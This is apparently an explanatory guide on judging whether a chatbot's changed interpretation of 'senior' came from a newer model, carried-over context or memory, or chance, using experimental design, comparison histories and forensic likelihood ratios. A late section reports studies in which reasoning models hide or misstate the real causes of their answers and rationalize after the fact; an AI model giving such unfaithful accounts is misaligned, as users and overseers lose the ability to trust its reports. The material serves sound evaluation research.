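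The spread of the random effects can help the manager choose between adding terms and running each term more times. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication by Keller and colleagues, compares a set of questions about simple tables with a set about whether logical arguments were valid. The tested models averaged about 83% on each set. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent for the table questions than for the logic questions, but scores varied more from one table question to another. The manager should add terms if her pilot looked like the table questions, but extra runs of each term would be more useful if it looked like the logic questions.

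Keller and colleagues used mixed models to analyze results from 22 models on three benchmarks and got narrower margins of error than with simple averages. That precision depends on extra assumptions, such as normally distributed random effects, and the manager could hardly check them with only five or six terms.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a Bayesian version, which starts with a stated range of plausible values for each quantity and updates it with the data. It uses partial pooling, so a term with few runs gets an estimate closer to the average of the others. The researchers applied it to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with only about ten runs per task in each condition. They ran OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort and estimated the effect of effort separately for each model. The manager's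 interaction has the same structure, with the awards talk in place of reasoning effort.

More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but on hard ones the range of plausible effects included zero. These results don't establish that effort helps o3-mini more than o1 on hard tasks. To show that, the researchers would need an interval for the difference between the two effects. The same pattern could mislead the manager if she tests each model separately.

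On most GAIA tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model fitted their data better than an ordinary binomial model. The beta-binomial model gives each task its own success probability and allows many of these to lie close to 0 or 1. Ambiguous terms may show the same all-or-nothing pattern when a model has a stable default.

Their rule for deciding that two models perform equally well is less convincing. They accept equivalence if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's, but an interval based on very few runs can be wide enough to contain almost any other. To show no important interaction, the manager should decide in advance what size of interaction would be too small to matter, perhaps five points, and check that the whole interval for the interaction lies within that limit.

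### Running the four cells together

Alternating between the two models is no longer enough with four cells, so the manager should divide the experiment into blocks, each containing one run from every cell in random order. The question about senior staff needs 153 blocks of four runs, all within the same few hours and on pinned model snapshots.

Random order is safer than a fixed rotation, which could coincide with some other regular pattern, such as a server that slows down after every fourth request. A fault that affects only one model will still distort the comparison, but it will appear as a cluster of bad results in some blocks. She can then repeat those blocks in full instead of replacing only the runs that look wrong.

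### What crossover trials have to contend with

Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, in which each patient takes two drugs in turn. Half the patients take drug A first, and the other half take drug B first. Researchers compare how each patient does on the two drugs, and using both orders is meant to cancel out period effects, such as a disease that eases in summer. But the first drug may still be active when the patient starts the second.

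Suppose both drugs give an average score of 50, but drug A lingers and adds ten points to the next score. Patients who start with A average 50 on A and 60 on B. Patients who start with B average 50 on both. B seems ten points better in the first group and no better in the second, so averaging the two differences gives B a five-point advantage that doesn't exist.

The same four averages would appear if nothing lingered and B worked better in the second period. They would also appear if the patients who took A first were healthier in general and the effects of the drugs and periods happened to hide that difference in the first score. The basic design can't separate these explanations.

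In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed testing for carry-over first, usually at the 10% level. If the test found any, researchers would compare the drugs using only the first period. The procedure was popular for years, but Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that it is misleading. Chance differences between patients in the first period also make the test more likely to detect carry-over, so researchers switch to the first period just when it is least reliable. When the drugs are equally good and nothing carries over, a nominal 5% test wrongly finds a difference between them about 7% to 9.5% of the time. Stephen Senn, who wrote a standard textbook on these trials, advises against the preliminary test and recommends a wash-out period between treatments, long enough for the first drug to wear off.

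Starting a fresh session immediately removes the earlier context, so it serves the same purpose as the wash-out period between treatments in a drug trial. A tester who uses an API can confirm that the earlier text is gone by reading the request, whereas a doctor has to estimate how long a drug stays active. The tester can also run each combination of model and context hundreds of times in any order, while a patient usually receives each treatment once or twice.

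The manager would lose this advantage if she ran the cells in one conversation. She also couldn't balance the two orders, because if the awards talk came first, it would still be in the thread when she ran the cell meant to exclude it.

The provider may change the served system during the experiment, so resetting the model does not remove period effects. The experimenter still has to mix the order in which she runs the cells. Her scoring can drift too, so she should shuffle the answers and score them blind.

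### When the older model is no longer available

By October, the provider may have removed the older model from its chatbot. The model may still be available through the API, and if it is open-weight, she can run a downloaded copy. In either case, she should run all four cells the same way. If she used the API for the older model and the chatbot for the newer one, the measured model effect would include differences between the two services.

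If the older model is no longer available, she can still run the newer one without the awards talk to measure the context effect for that model. A rate of 0.60 without the talk and 0.90 with it would mean that the talk added 30 percentage points. If the rate was also 0.90 without the talk, the October answer would probably have been right anyway. A rate near zero without it would mean that the newer model's success depended on the talk.

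This one extra cell can't show whether the newer model is better than the older one. Even if the newer model scores 0.90 without any context, the older model might have done so too, and the June miss might have been chance. The cell also can't show what the older model would have done with the awards talk.

The last gap would matter even if she had saved enough runs from June to know that the older model's rate without the talk was 0.30. The following two possibilities fit the other three cells equally well:

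| Older model with the talk | Interaction | Averaged model effect | Averaged context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the second case, the awards talk alone would have produced the whole improvement. The missing rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so the interaction could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.60, and the averaged model effect from 0.10 to 0.60. More runs of the newer model would not narrow these ranges. She could test another old model from the same family to see which values are plausible, but even closely related models can differ in how well they use the same text, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do.

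## Choosing comparison histories

Running each model with and without the awards discussion measures the effect of the whole discussion. But adding the discussion also makes the context longer, introduces the topic of staff awards, sets a tone and shows the model an earlier answer in a certain format. Any of these could change how the model reads "senior", even if the manager's comments about length of service had no effect.

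To separate these effects, she needs comparison histories, which are earlier conversations she supplies as controls. Each keeps some features of the real conversation and changes others.

### Five histories for the manager's question

Suppose the saved discussion is one message from the manager and one reply. The word "senior" does not appear in the message, and only the message's second sentence gives a clue to what she means by it.

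| History | The manager's message |
|---|---|
| Original | "Help me plan a staff awards dinner for 40 guests. The awards go to whoever has the most years here, not whoever has the highest post. I need a running order for the evening." |
| Unrelated, equal length | "Help me plan the office move for our 40 desks. The van should take whatever is nearest the lift first, not whatever is the heaviest item. I need a packing list for the morning." |
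| Sentence removed | "Help me plan a staff awards dinner for 40 guests. I need a running order for the evening." |
| Paraphrase | "I'm organising a dinner for 40 where we hand out staff awards. We choose winners by how long they've been with the company and ignore job titles. Please draft a timetable for the night." |
| Opposite reading | "Help me plan a staff awards dinner for 40 guests. The awards go to whoever has the highest post, not whoever has the most years here. I need a running order for the evening." |
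| Fact alone | "Our staff awards go to whoever has the most years here, not whoever has the highest post." |

The unrelated history has as many words as the original. If it raises the reading rate just as much, the gain comes from a longer context or from any earlier conversation. Irrelevant dialogue gave no gain in the robot experiment by Cecchinato and colleagues, but the result might differ with another model or task.

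Removing the sentence keeps the topic, tone and format, so any gain that remains must come from one of those. Paraphrasing the sentence keeps its information but changes the wording, so if the gain disappears, the model was probably responding to a particular phrase.

The opposite history uses the same words as the original but swaps two phrases, so the two match in length, topic and vocabulary and differ only in information. This rules out the possibility that merely mentioning years of service pushes the model towards that reading.

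A history containing only the one-line fact shows whether the rest of the conversation contributes anything. If that line works as well as the whole discussion, the company could put it in a system prompt and leave out the rest.

### Which results would show carry-over

If the information in the history causes the gain, changing that information should change the reading. The model should choose length of service less often when the sentence is missing and about as often when it is paraphrased. It should favor job rank when the history supports that reading. The table gives made-up rates for the length-of-service reading, starting from the newer model's 60% without the discussion and 90% with it. Each column assumes that only one factor causes the gain.

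| History supplied | Information | Length | Topic | Particular words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Original | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Unrelated, equal length | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Sentence removed | 60 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| Paraphrase | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Opposite reading | 15 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Fact alone | 90 | 75 | 90 | 90 |

Priming by a phrase such as "most years" would produce the rates in the last column. Removing the sentence lowers the rate to 60% in both columns, so comparing the original and shortened histories can't separate priming from real use of the information. The opposite history separates them because it still contains the phrase.

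In real results, the gain will often have more than one cause. If the rate is 70% with the sentence removed, the topic and the rest of the conversation probably account for 10 points of the gain and the sentence for the other 20.

The manager should also record which reading each miss uses. A fall to 15% is a reversal only if most of the answers now rank people by post. If most are instead questions about what she means, the history has made the model less certain without changing its reading.

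The reversal takes the fewest runs to detect. By the earlier formula, distinguishing 90% from 15% takes roughly six runs per history, and distinguishing 90% from 60% takes 32. Showing that the paraphrase works as well as the original takes many more. If both true rates are 90%, she needs about 154 runs of each to show that the rates differ by less than ten points.

### Why the baseline must be another edit

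Removing the sentence might change the answer simply because the text is different. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with medical questions. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of exam questions, and left out any in which the patient's gender mattered clinically. They swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and counted how often a model's answer changed. Then they had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence in each original question, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share of the tokens as the gender swap had.

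| Model | Answers changed by gender swap (%) | Answers changed by rewording (%) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9 | 14.1 | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.038 |

For the smaller model, the two edits changed answers at about the same rate, which is the only result the paper's abstract gives. The larger model was significantly more sensitive to the gender swap, though the difference was small, at 1.4 points or about 13 questions.

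Anyone who compared the gender swap with no edit would have attributed all of the 14.9% to gender. The manager would make the same mistake if she removed the sentence about years of service and attributed the whole fall in the reading rate to what that sentence says. In a longer discussion, she can also remove an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about the menu. If the rate falls from 90% to 60% without the years-of-service sentence, and from 90% to 84% without the menu sentence, only 24 of the 30 points are due to what the years-of-service sentence says.

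The two edits have to be similar in size. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their symptoms at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%.

Repeated runs of an unedited prompt measure only sampling variance, so they can't replace an edited comparison history. The researchers tested four edits on three medical questions with two models, for 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. The edit's effect also stood out from that of a paraphrase of similar size in only two of those 14. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a change larger than sampling noise is not enough to show that a particular fact caused it.

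A count of changed answers also ignores direction. In another of the paper's experiments, models decided whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5. Yet the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because most of the original choices were not close. A real clue should shift answers towards one reading, whereas irrelevant edits may shift them in both directions. The manager should therefore compare reading rates, which show the direction of the change, and try several irrelevant deletions in case one raises or lowers the rate by chance.

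This kind of baseline can also hide real effects. If a supposedly harmless paraphrase changes the meaning, it alters more answers than it should, and the edit of interest then has to alter even more to stand out. Yang and colleagues checked that their method could still detect an obvious effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one. The manager can run a similar check by adding the line "By senior I mean length of service." If that doesn't bring the reading rate close to 100%, something is wrong with her set-up or scoring, and she could conclude little from a weak result from the awards discussion.

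### Clues that fail however often they appear

A clue that works for one question may have no effect on another. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave six small open-weight models a question followed by a sentence asserting a particular answer, repeated up to 1,000 times. Some answers changed almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and others never changed.

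Their explanation uses the gap between two logits after *N* repetitions:

*g*(*N*) = logit of the asserted answer − logit of the original answer

The asserted answer becomes more likely than the original when *g* rises above zero. Hu and colleagues prove that *g* approaches a fixed limit as *N* grows, under assumptions that include an unlimited context window. This happens because a model combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, and once copies of one sentence fill most of the context, another copy hardly changes the average. If the limit is below zero, no amount of repetition will make the asserted answer more likely than the original. In 80% to 86% of cases, averaged over the six models, estimates of this limit correctly predicted whether an answer would change.

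If the awards sentence has no effect, the manager can't assume that repeating it will help. She also can't conclude that the model doesn't use context, because a different question or clue might give a different result.

The reading rate can change a lot even when the top answer stays the same. Suppose there are two possible answers and the clue moves *g* from −3 to −0.5. Greedy decoding gives the original answer both times, but at a temperature of 1 the chance of the other answer rises from 5% to 38%. She should test her histories at the temperature people use.

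The study is only an indirect guide to her question. It used factual questions and stated the answer outright, whereas the awards sentence hints at a meaning. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, and a larger one might respond differently.

### When editing spoils a history

Removing a sentence from the manager's message may not remove the information, because the chatbot's reply probably used it, for example by scheduling "presentations to our longest-serving colleagues" after dessert. If she leaves the reply unchanged, the clue remains in the context, and the conversation becomes slightly incoherent because the reply mentions a rule that nobody gave.

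She can edit both messages, and it's usually better to replace the sentence than to delete it. "The awards are glass plaques, and a firm in Leeds will engrave each winner's name" fits the conversation without favouring any reading. It also keeps the length the same, whereas deleting the sentence would remove nearly half of her message. A colleague who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment could then read the edited history and guess what she means by "senior". If several colleagues guess length of service, the history probably still contains a clue.

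Paraphrases can lose a clue or add one. "The awards go to our veterans" might suggest age as much as years of service, while "the awards go to our most senior people" adds the word she is testing. She should write several paraphrases and check each one the same way. A difference between them may show which part of the wording matters.

Long paraphrases are also hard to match in size. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens as the edit under test, within half a percentage point. It succeeded for 153 of the 157 smallest edits, but for only 43 of the 196 that changed more than a fifth of the text. Changing one sentence in an otherwise identical history is therefore easier to interpret than a complete rewrite.

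### Giving one model another model's answers

A particular model wrote the reply in the saved discussion. If the manager pastes that discussion into the context of both models, at least one of them receives a conversation it would not have produced. Both models get the same text, as her experiment requires, but it may suit one better than the other.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied this problem in AI agents that carry out a series of linked tasks, such as buying compatible products from an online shop. Partway through, a different model took over and received the full record of the first model's work. The researchers then measured habits such as the average length of a search query. If *v* is the average for some habit, the shift when model Y inherits the history of model X is:

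π = (*v*(Y with X's history) − *v*(Y)) / (*v*(X) − *v*(Y))

A value of 0 means that Y keeps its own habit, and 1 means that it matches X.

Models tended to move towards the habits in the history they received. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 normally wrote short search queries, but wrote more detailed ones after inheriting the 27-billion-parameter version's history. Its success rate on the remaining shopping tasks rose by about 35 points. Stronger models generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history. Both patterns persisted in comparisons limited to histories with the same record of successes and failures, so earlier mistakes can't fully explain them.

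If the older model wrote the saved reply, the newer model might copy its habits, such as choosing one meaning without mentioning the others, and the manager would underestimate the newer model. Even a short history can have this effect. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), switching models for only the last turn changed results significantly, sometimes for the better. Replies written by people or taken from an answer key don't avoid the problem either. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software functions in conversation, warns that a model may imitate the correct replies in its context and score too well on later turns.

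She could let each model write its own reply to the message about the dinner. This is closer to what each model's users would experience, but the contexts would then differ. If the newer model's reply repeats the rule about years of service and the older one's doesn't, the newer model will have received the clue twice. In longer conversations, reusing the user's messages is also a problem, because the later ones respond to what the first model wrote. *TurnFlow* (2026), which tests models in conversations with simulated users, found that reusing the user's messages from one model's conversation often changed another model's results.

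Another option is to replace the reply with neutral text. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit. Every reply except the last was replaced with "Acknowledged", and the model then wrote its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.027 over 2,973 conversations. To check whether the shorter context caused the gain, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply in a subset of 264 conversations. This raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for a single "Acknowledged", so removing the replies' content accounted for nearly all of the gain in that subset.

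This would suit the manager because the clue is in her own message. However, no chatbot would answer a request for a running order with "Acknowledged", so the result might not apply to ordinary conversations. A summary of the discussion would look more natural, and Choi and colleagues found that summaries reduced the transfer of habits. But summaries can lose useful content. When the smaller Qwen model received a summary of the larger one's work instead of the full record, its average success rate fell from 28.6% to 14.7%.

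A saved conversation may also lack the working that a reasoning model wrote before each reply. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, removed this working from earlier turns while eight models carried out tasks with software tools. The change in success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model. Model size did not explain the differences. A short chat about a dinner has much less working to lose, but the same saved text could still put one model at a disadvantage, which the manager might mistake for a difference in how well the models use context.

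She can test whether it matters which model wrote the reply by having each model answer the dinner message once, then giving both versions of the conversation to both models. If the newer model does better by about the same amount with either reply, the choice of reply hardly affects her comparison. If each model does better with its own reply, she should report the two results separately, because the gap between the models depends on which one wrote the history.

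## Judging a past result that cannot be rerun

Suppose the provider has withdrawn the June model and has since changed the October one, so the manager can't repeat any of the four combinations of model and context. She has only her two old answers and any surviving records, but she can still work out how strongly they favour one explanation over another.

### What a likelihood ratio measures

Forensic scientists can't rerun a burglary either. They often use the likelihood ratio, the measure applied earlier to clues in the context. For two explanations, A and B, it is:

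LR = P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence fits both equally well.

Suppose the reading rate in June was 0.30, and that either a better model or the awards discussion would have raised it to 0.60.

| Explanation | June miss | October hit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance: the rate stayed at 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| A better model raised it to 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
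| Context raised it to 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The two answers favour either a better model or context over chance by two to one. Between model and context the ratio is 1.

A ratio of two to one is very little evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, includes a scale for putting ratios into words. For the lowest ratios, from about 1 to 3, the expert should state that the observations "do not assist" in choosing between the explanations.

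The June miss has the same probability in every row, so it cancels out and leaves a ratio of 0.60 / 0.30, or 2. Even if the October rate had been 100%, the ratio would have been only 3.3. If the manager asked three times in October and kept the best answer, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4.

The likelihood ratio of 2 means that the answers are twice as probable if the model improved. Concluding from this that the model is twice as likely to have improved as not is an easy mistake, which the Regulator calls the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. If she gave improvement odds of 1 to 9 before seeing the answers, the same odds rule as before now gives odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%.

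### Details that only the earlier exchange could supply

A detail in the October answer can do much more to separate the explanations if it appears elsewhere only in the awards discussion. Suppose the answer ends with an offer to add the names to the running order for a dinner for 40. Neither her question nor the staff records mention a dinner. She might guess that half of all answers would contain such a detail if the discussion had reached the context, but only one in 100 otherwise:

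LR = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* uses the same ratio in a forensic example, where fibres give 50 times more support to the claim that something happened in the living room than to the claim that it happened in the bedroom. If the chatbot inserts old discussions in one run out of ten, the manager starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the old discussion was present in this run. The evidence about the dinner multiplies those odds by 50, giving 50 to 9, or a probability of about 85%.

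But the detail is evidence only that the discussion reached the model, not that it changed the reading. The newer model might have read "senior" as length of service anyway. In the earlier example, it did so 60% of the time without the awards talk and 90% of the time with it. If the talk never turns a hit into a miss, 60 of every 90 hits would have happened without it. Even if she were certain that the discussion was in the context, the chance that her hit depended on it would be only one in three.

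Her figures of 0.5 and 0.01 are also guesses, and the real ones may be much closer together. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) reports simulated conversations with four assistant models, with and without facts about the user from memory. With memory, the models used the facts in 40% to 81% of conversations, depending on the model. Without it, they still did so in 11% to 28%, perhaps because the simulated user mentioned a fact or the assistant guessed it. Each model used the facts about 3 to 4 times as often with memory as without, so an ordinary remembered fact is far weaker evidence than the dinner for 40.

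The absence of a telltale detail is even weaker evidence. Under the manager's guesses, the probability that an answer lacks one is 0.5 with carry-over and 0.99 without it, so its absence counts about two to one against carry-over. Memory can change an answer without leaving any sign. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions and varied only what the system prompt listed as memories of the user. Adding a line that said the user preferred short, simple answers raised the share of answers missing a critical fact from 4–16% to 12–64%, depending on the model. Of the answers with such a gap, 78–96% gave no sign that anything was missing. When the models had written their own notes after an earlier chat, the range was 75–94%. Cahyono measured whether the answers indicated an omission, which is slightly different from whether they mentioned the memory, but a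 user comparing two such answers would have had little reason to suspect either answer.

### Whether a detail is too specific to be a guess

The manager should first check whether the model could have picked up the dinner from another source, such as a file name, a column of the staff records or a web page it searched. If so, its mention of the dinner would not be evidence of carry-over from the awards discussion.

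She also has to compare answers that use the same reading. Any answer that ranks people by years of service might mention long-service awards, because the two ideas often occur together, so a mention of awards adds little evidence once she knows which reading the answer used. An answer is much less likely to arrive at the number of guests by association.

A pair of answers in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of ChatGPT's 2026 memory system, shows how specific a detail may need to be to reveal that an answer used memory. The user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". With memory, the answer names a Sony A1 II camera in a Nauticam NA-A1II housing, with Backscatter Mini Flash 3 and Inon Z-330 flash units. Without memory, the answer is a general checklist, but it also mentions Sony, Nauticam, Backscatter and Inon. One of its examples combines a Sony camera, a Nauticam housing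 and an Inon-compatible flash. Because all four brands appear without memory, only the exact model numbers reveal its use. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, so the use of memory may be less obvious in other personalised answers.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes three ways an assistant's reply can reveal a fact about the user: references, confirmation questions and presuppositions. In the manager's case, "your dinner for 40" would be a reference, and "Is this for the awards dinner?" would be a confirmation question. A presupposition is content that suits only some users, such as advice on engraving the winners' names. Presuppositions are usually the hardest to judge, because the same content often suits many people. The length-of-service reading is also a presupposition, but the manager has already counted it as the October hit, so she can't count it again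 as a telltale detail.

She can estimate how often the dinner would appear by accident by asking a current model her question in fresh sessions. This is better than intuition, though it doesn't rerun the October model. If the true rate were 1%, 300 runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no dinner. She should count only runs that use the length-of-service reading, as the October answer did.

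A long earlier conversation also makes a coincidental match more likely. If it contains 20 details, and each has a 1% chance of turning up by accident, the chance of at least one match is 18%. Even if carry-over would produce a match 90% of the time, a match is then only 5 times as likely with carry-over as by accident. A colleague who hasn't read the awards discussion can mark everything in the October answer that seems to come from outside the question and the records. If the colleague marks the dinner, the manager knows that it stands out even to someone who wasn't looking for it.

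Near matches deserve less weight than exact ones. The "software engineer in climate tech" in d_el_ez's report was only a near match.

Ratios for details from the same source shouldn't be multiplied together. If "dinner" and "40 guests" each have a ratio of 50, their combined ratio isn't 2,500, because a model that receives one will normally receive the other. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating linked observations as independent counts the same evidence twice.

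### Which records are worth finding

The best records show directly what each model received and which model answered.

| Rank | Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full request logs | The exact text and settings sent | Whether the text changed the reading |
| 2 | Model identifier and date | Which snapshot or alias was requested | The context, and changes behind an alias |
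| 3 | Memory settings at the time | Which routes were open | What came through them |
| 4 | Release notes | When a model or feature was released | Which model answered her |
| 5 | Exported chats | What earlier text existed | Whether a later run received it |
| 6 | Screenshots | The wording of an answer | Anything outside the picture |

If the October answer contains a detail that may have come from the earlier exchange, the export of that exchange moves up to second priority, because nobody can check the detail's source without the export.

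A request log that includes the text the provider added would show whether the awards discussion was in the context. Ideally, the log would also link each stored memory to the conversation that produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, recommends labelling memories as raw observations, extracted facts, inferences or revisions. Without such labels, it may be impossible to tell whether a note like "values loyal staff" came from the awards discussion or from something else.

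*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) argues that even a complete list of retrieved memories may not show which ones mattered. For example, if a service always retrieves the awards note together with another note about loyal staff, their effects can't be separated afterwards.

Memory settings are useful only if she recorded them at the time. Today's settings page doesn't show what was switched on in June, and ChatGPT's memory summary changes with new conversations. Some plans include a version history for saved memories, which is worth checking. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, but that is too short for a comparison across four months.

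Release notes can narrow down the possible models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-6 began to reach paid users in ChatGPT's Chat tab on 7 October 2026, and free users a day later. Most paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, and free accounts got GPT-6 Luna. The manager's October answer can't have come from this release if it dates from the 5th, but it might have if it dates from the 8th. The date alone wouldn't settle it, because a rollout doesn't reach every account at once. She would also need to know which plan she was on.

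Exported chats sometimes show when ChatGPT saved a memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) identified these saves in users' chat data by searching for messages from a tool called "bio" containing the words "model set context updated". Such a message in September would show that something from the awards discussion had become a saved memory before the October run. Not finding one would be much weaker evidence that nothing had carried over, because ChatGPT also builds memories in the background from past chats.

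A screenshot is more useful if it includes the list of sources below the answer, which OpenAI leaves out of shared links. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reports that OpenAI introduced the list with that model, so its absence from an older answer is not evidence either way.

### Asking the model why it answered that way

The manager could reopen the October conversation and ask, "Why did you take 'senior' to mean length of service?" The reply would be fluent, but it might come from a different model, since the provider has changed the October one. Even the same model would be generating new text with its old answer in the context. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this new computation uses whatever led to the original answer. The model could construct a plausible reason from the answer alone.

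Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' explanations of their own outputs in cases where the researchers knew the real cause. They asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted text into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave out an obvious choice. The obvious choices appeared in more than 99% of lists without the inserted text and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

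| Model | Admitted an extreme reason (%) | Admitted a plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |

One extreme inserted reason was hatred of humans, and a plausible one was that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. The models often gave an unrelated reason instead, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists. These rates may be somewhat too low, because some models may have been asked to explain an omission they hadn't made. The paper describes the follow-up question in one place as covering only changed lists, and in another as covering every list with an insertion. Talk of an awards dinner is also harmless, so the higher column is probably the better guide for the manager.

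An answer may also leave out an influence that appears in the model's working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which 12 open-weight reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. Only 33% of the answers mentioned the hint. In 55% of cases it appeared in the working but not in the answer, and in 12% it appeared in neither. The type of hint most like carry-over referred to a supposed earlier answer, and in 72% of the 652 cases of this type, the hint appeared only in the working. Young searched for keywords such as "previously" and "consistent", which can occur in a model's working for other reasons, so the true figures for the working may be lower.

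Explanations requested after the fact may be especially unreliable. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compared several kinds of hint on three small models. Asking a model to explain an answer already filled in for it produced the most motivated reasoning, in which the model argues towards a given conclusion. The manager's question in the old conversation has much the same form.

Explanations still have some value despite these results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately when they could read its explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text slightly so that their own verdict on it would change. Larger models were much better at this, which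 suggests that they can often identify what their answers depend on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so counting mentions may understate models' honesty.

Training could also improve the reports. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training taught models to rely on signals that were only correlated with the internal state they were reporting. Training on cases where the researchers had altered that state gave more accurate reports, but a chatbot user can't tell which kind of report she is getting.

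To calculate a likelihood ratio, the manager needs to know how often a model attributes its answer to the awards discussion when the discussion affected that answer, and how often it does so when the discussion had no effect. The figures from Hao and colleagues and from Young are relevant only to the first rate. The second could be high if she asks a leading question, since GPT-4o's account of the blurred pictures changed with the tester's prompting.

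If the reply mentions a dinner for 40 that appears nowhere in the reopened conversation, the detail must have come from outside that conversation. This shows that the chatbot's memory supplies the detail now, but not that it did so in the October run. The service may have stored the detail after that run, or retrieved it this time only because her new question was about long service. She can use the reply as a hint about which records to look for.

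### Wording an honest report

The numbers in a report should be no more precise than the evidence behind them. Two experts at NIST have cautioned that a likelihood ratio can bring an expert's personal preferences into court testimony. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, good data justify a calculated ratio, limited data justify an order of magnitude such as "between ten and one hundred times", and experience alone justifies only a verbal judgement, labelled as such. The Regulator also advises against writing that findings are "consistent with" an explanation when the writer hasn't considered an alternative, because the findings may fit the alternative equally well.

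If only the two answers survive, the manager could write:

> In June, an older model took "senior" to mean job rank. In October, a newer model was given the same question and took the word to mean length of service. There is only one answer from each model, and no record of what else the newer one received. These answers don't help decide whether the model, the context or chance caused the difference.

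If she also has a telltale detail and has checked it against fresh runs, she can go further:

> "The October answer mentions a dinner for 40. That detail appears in a September chat but not in the question or the staff records, and it did not appear in any of 300 fresh runs in which a current model read 'senior' as length of service. We estimate, partly by judgement, that the mention is tens of times more probable if text from the September chat reached the model than if it did not. The newer model might still have chosen the same meaning without that text."

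A complete log supports the firmest statement. Suppose it shows that the October context contained nothing from earlier exchanges:

> "The complete October input contained no text from earlier chats or stored memory, so carry-over did not cause the better answer. The June input was the same apart from the model requested. A difference between the two served systems or chance could explain the result. One answer from each is too few to show that the newer model interprets the question better."
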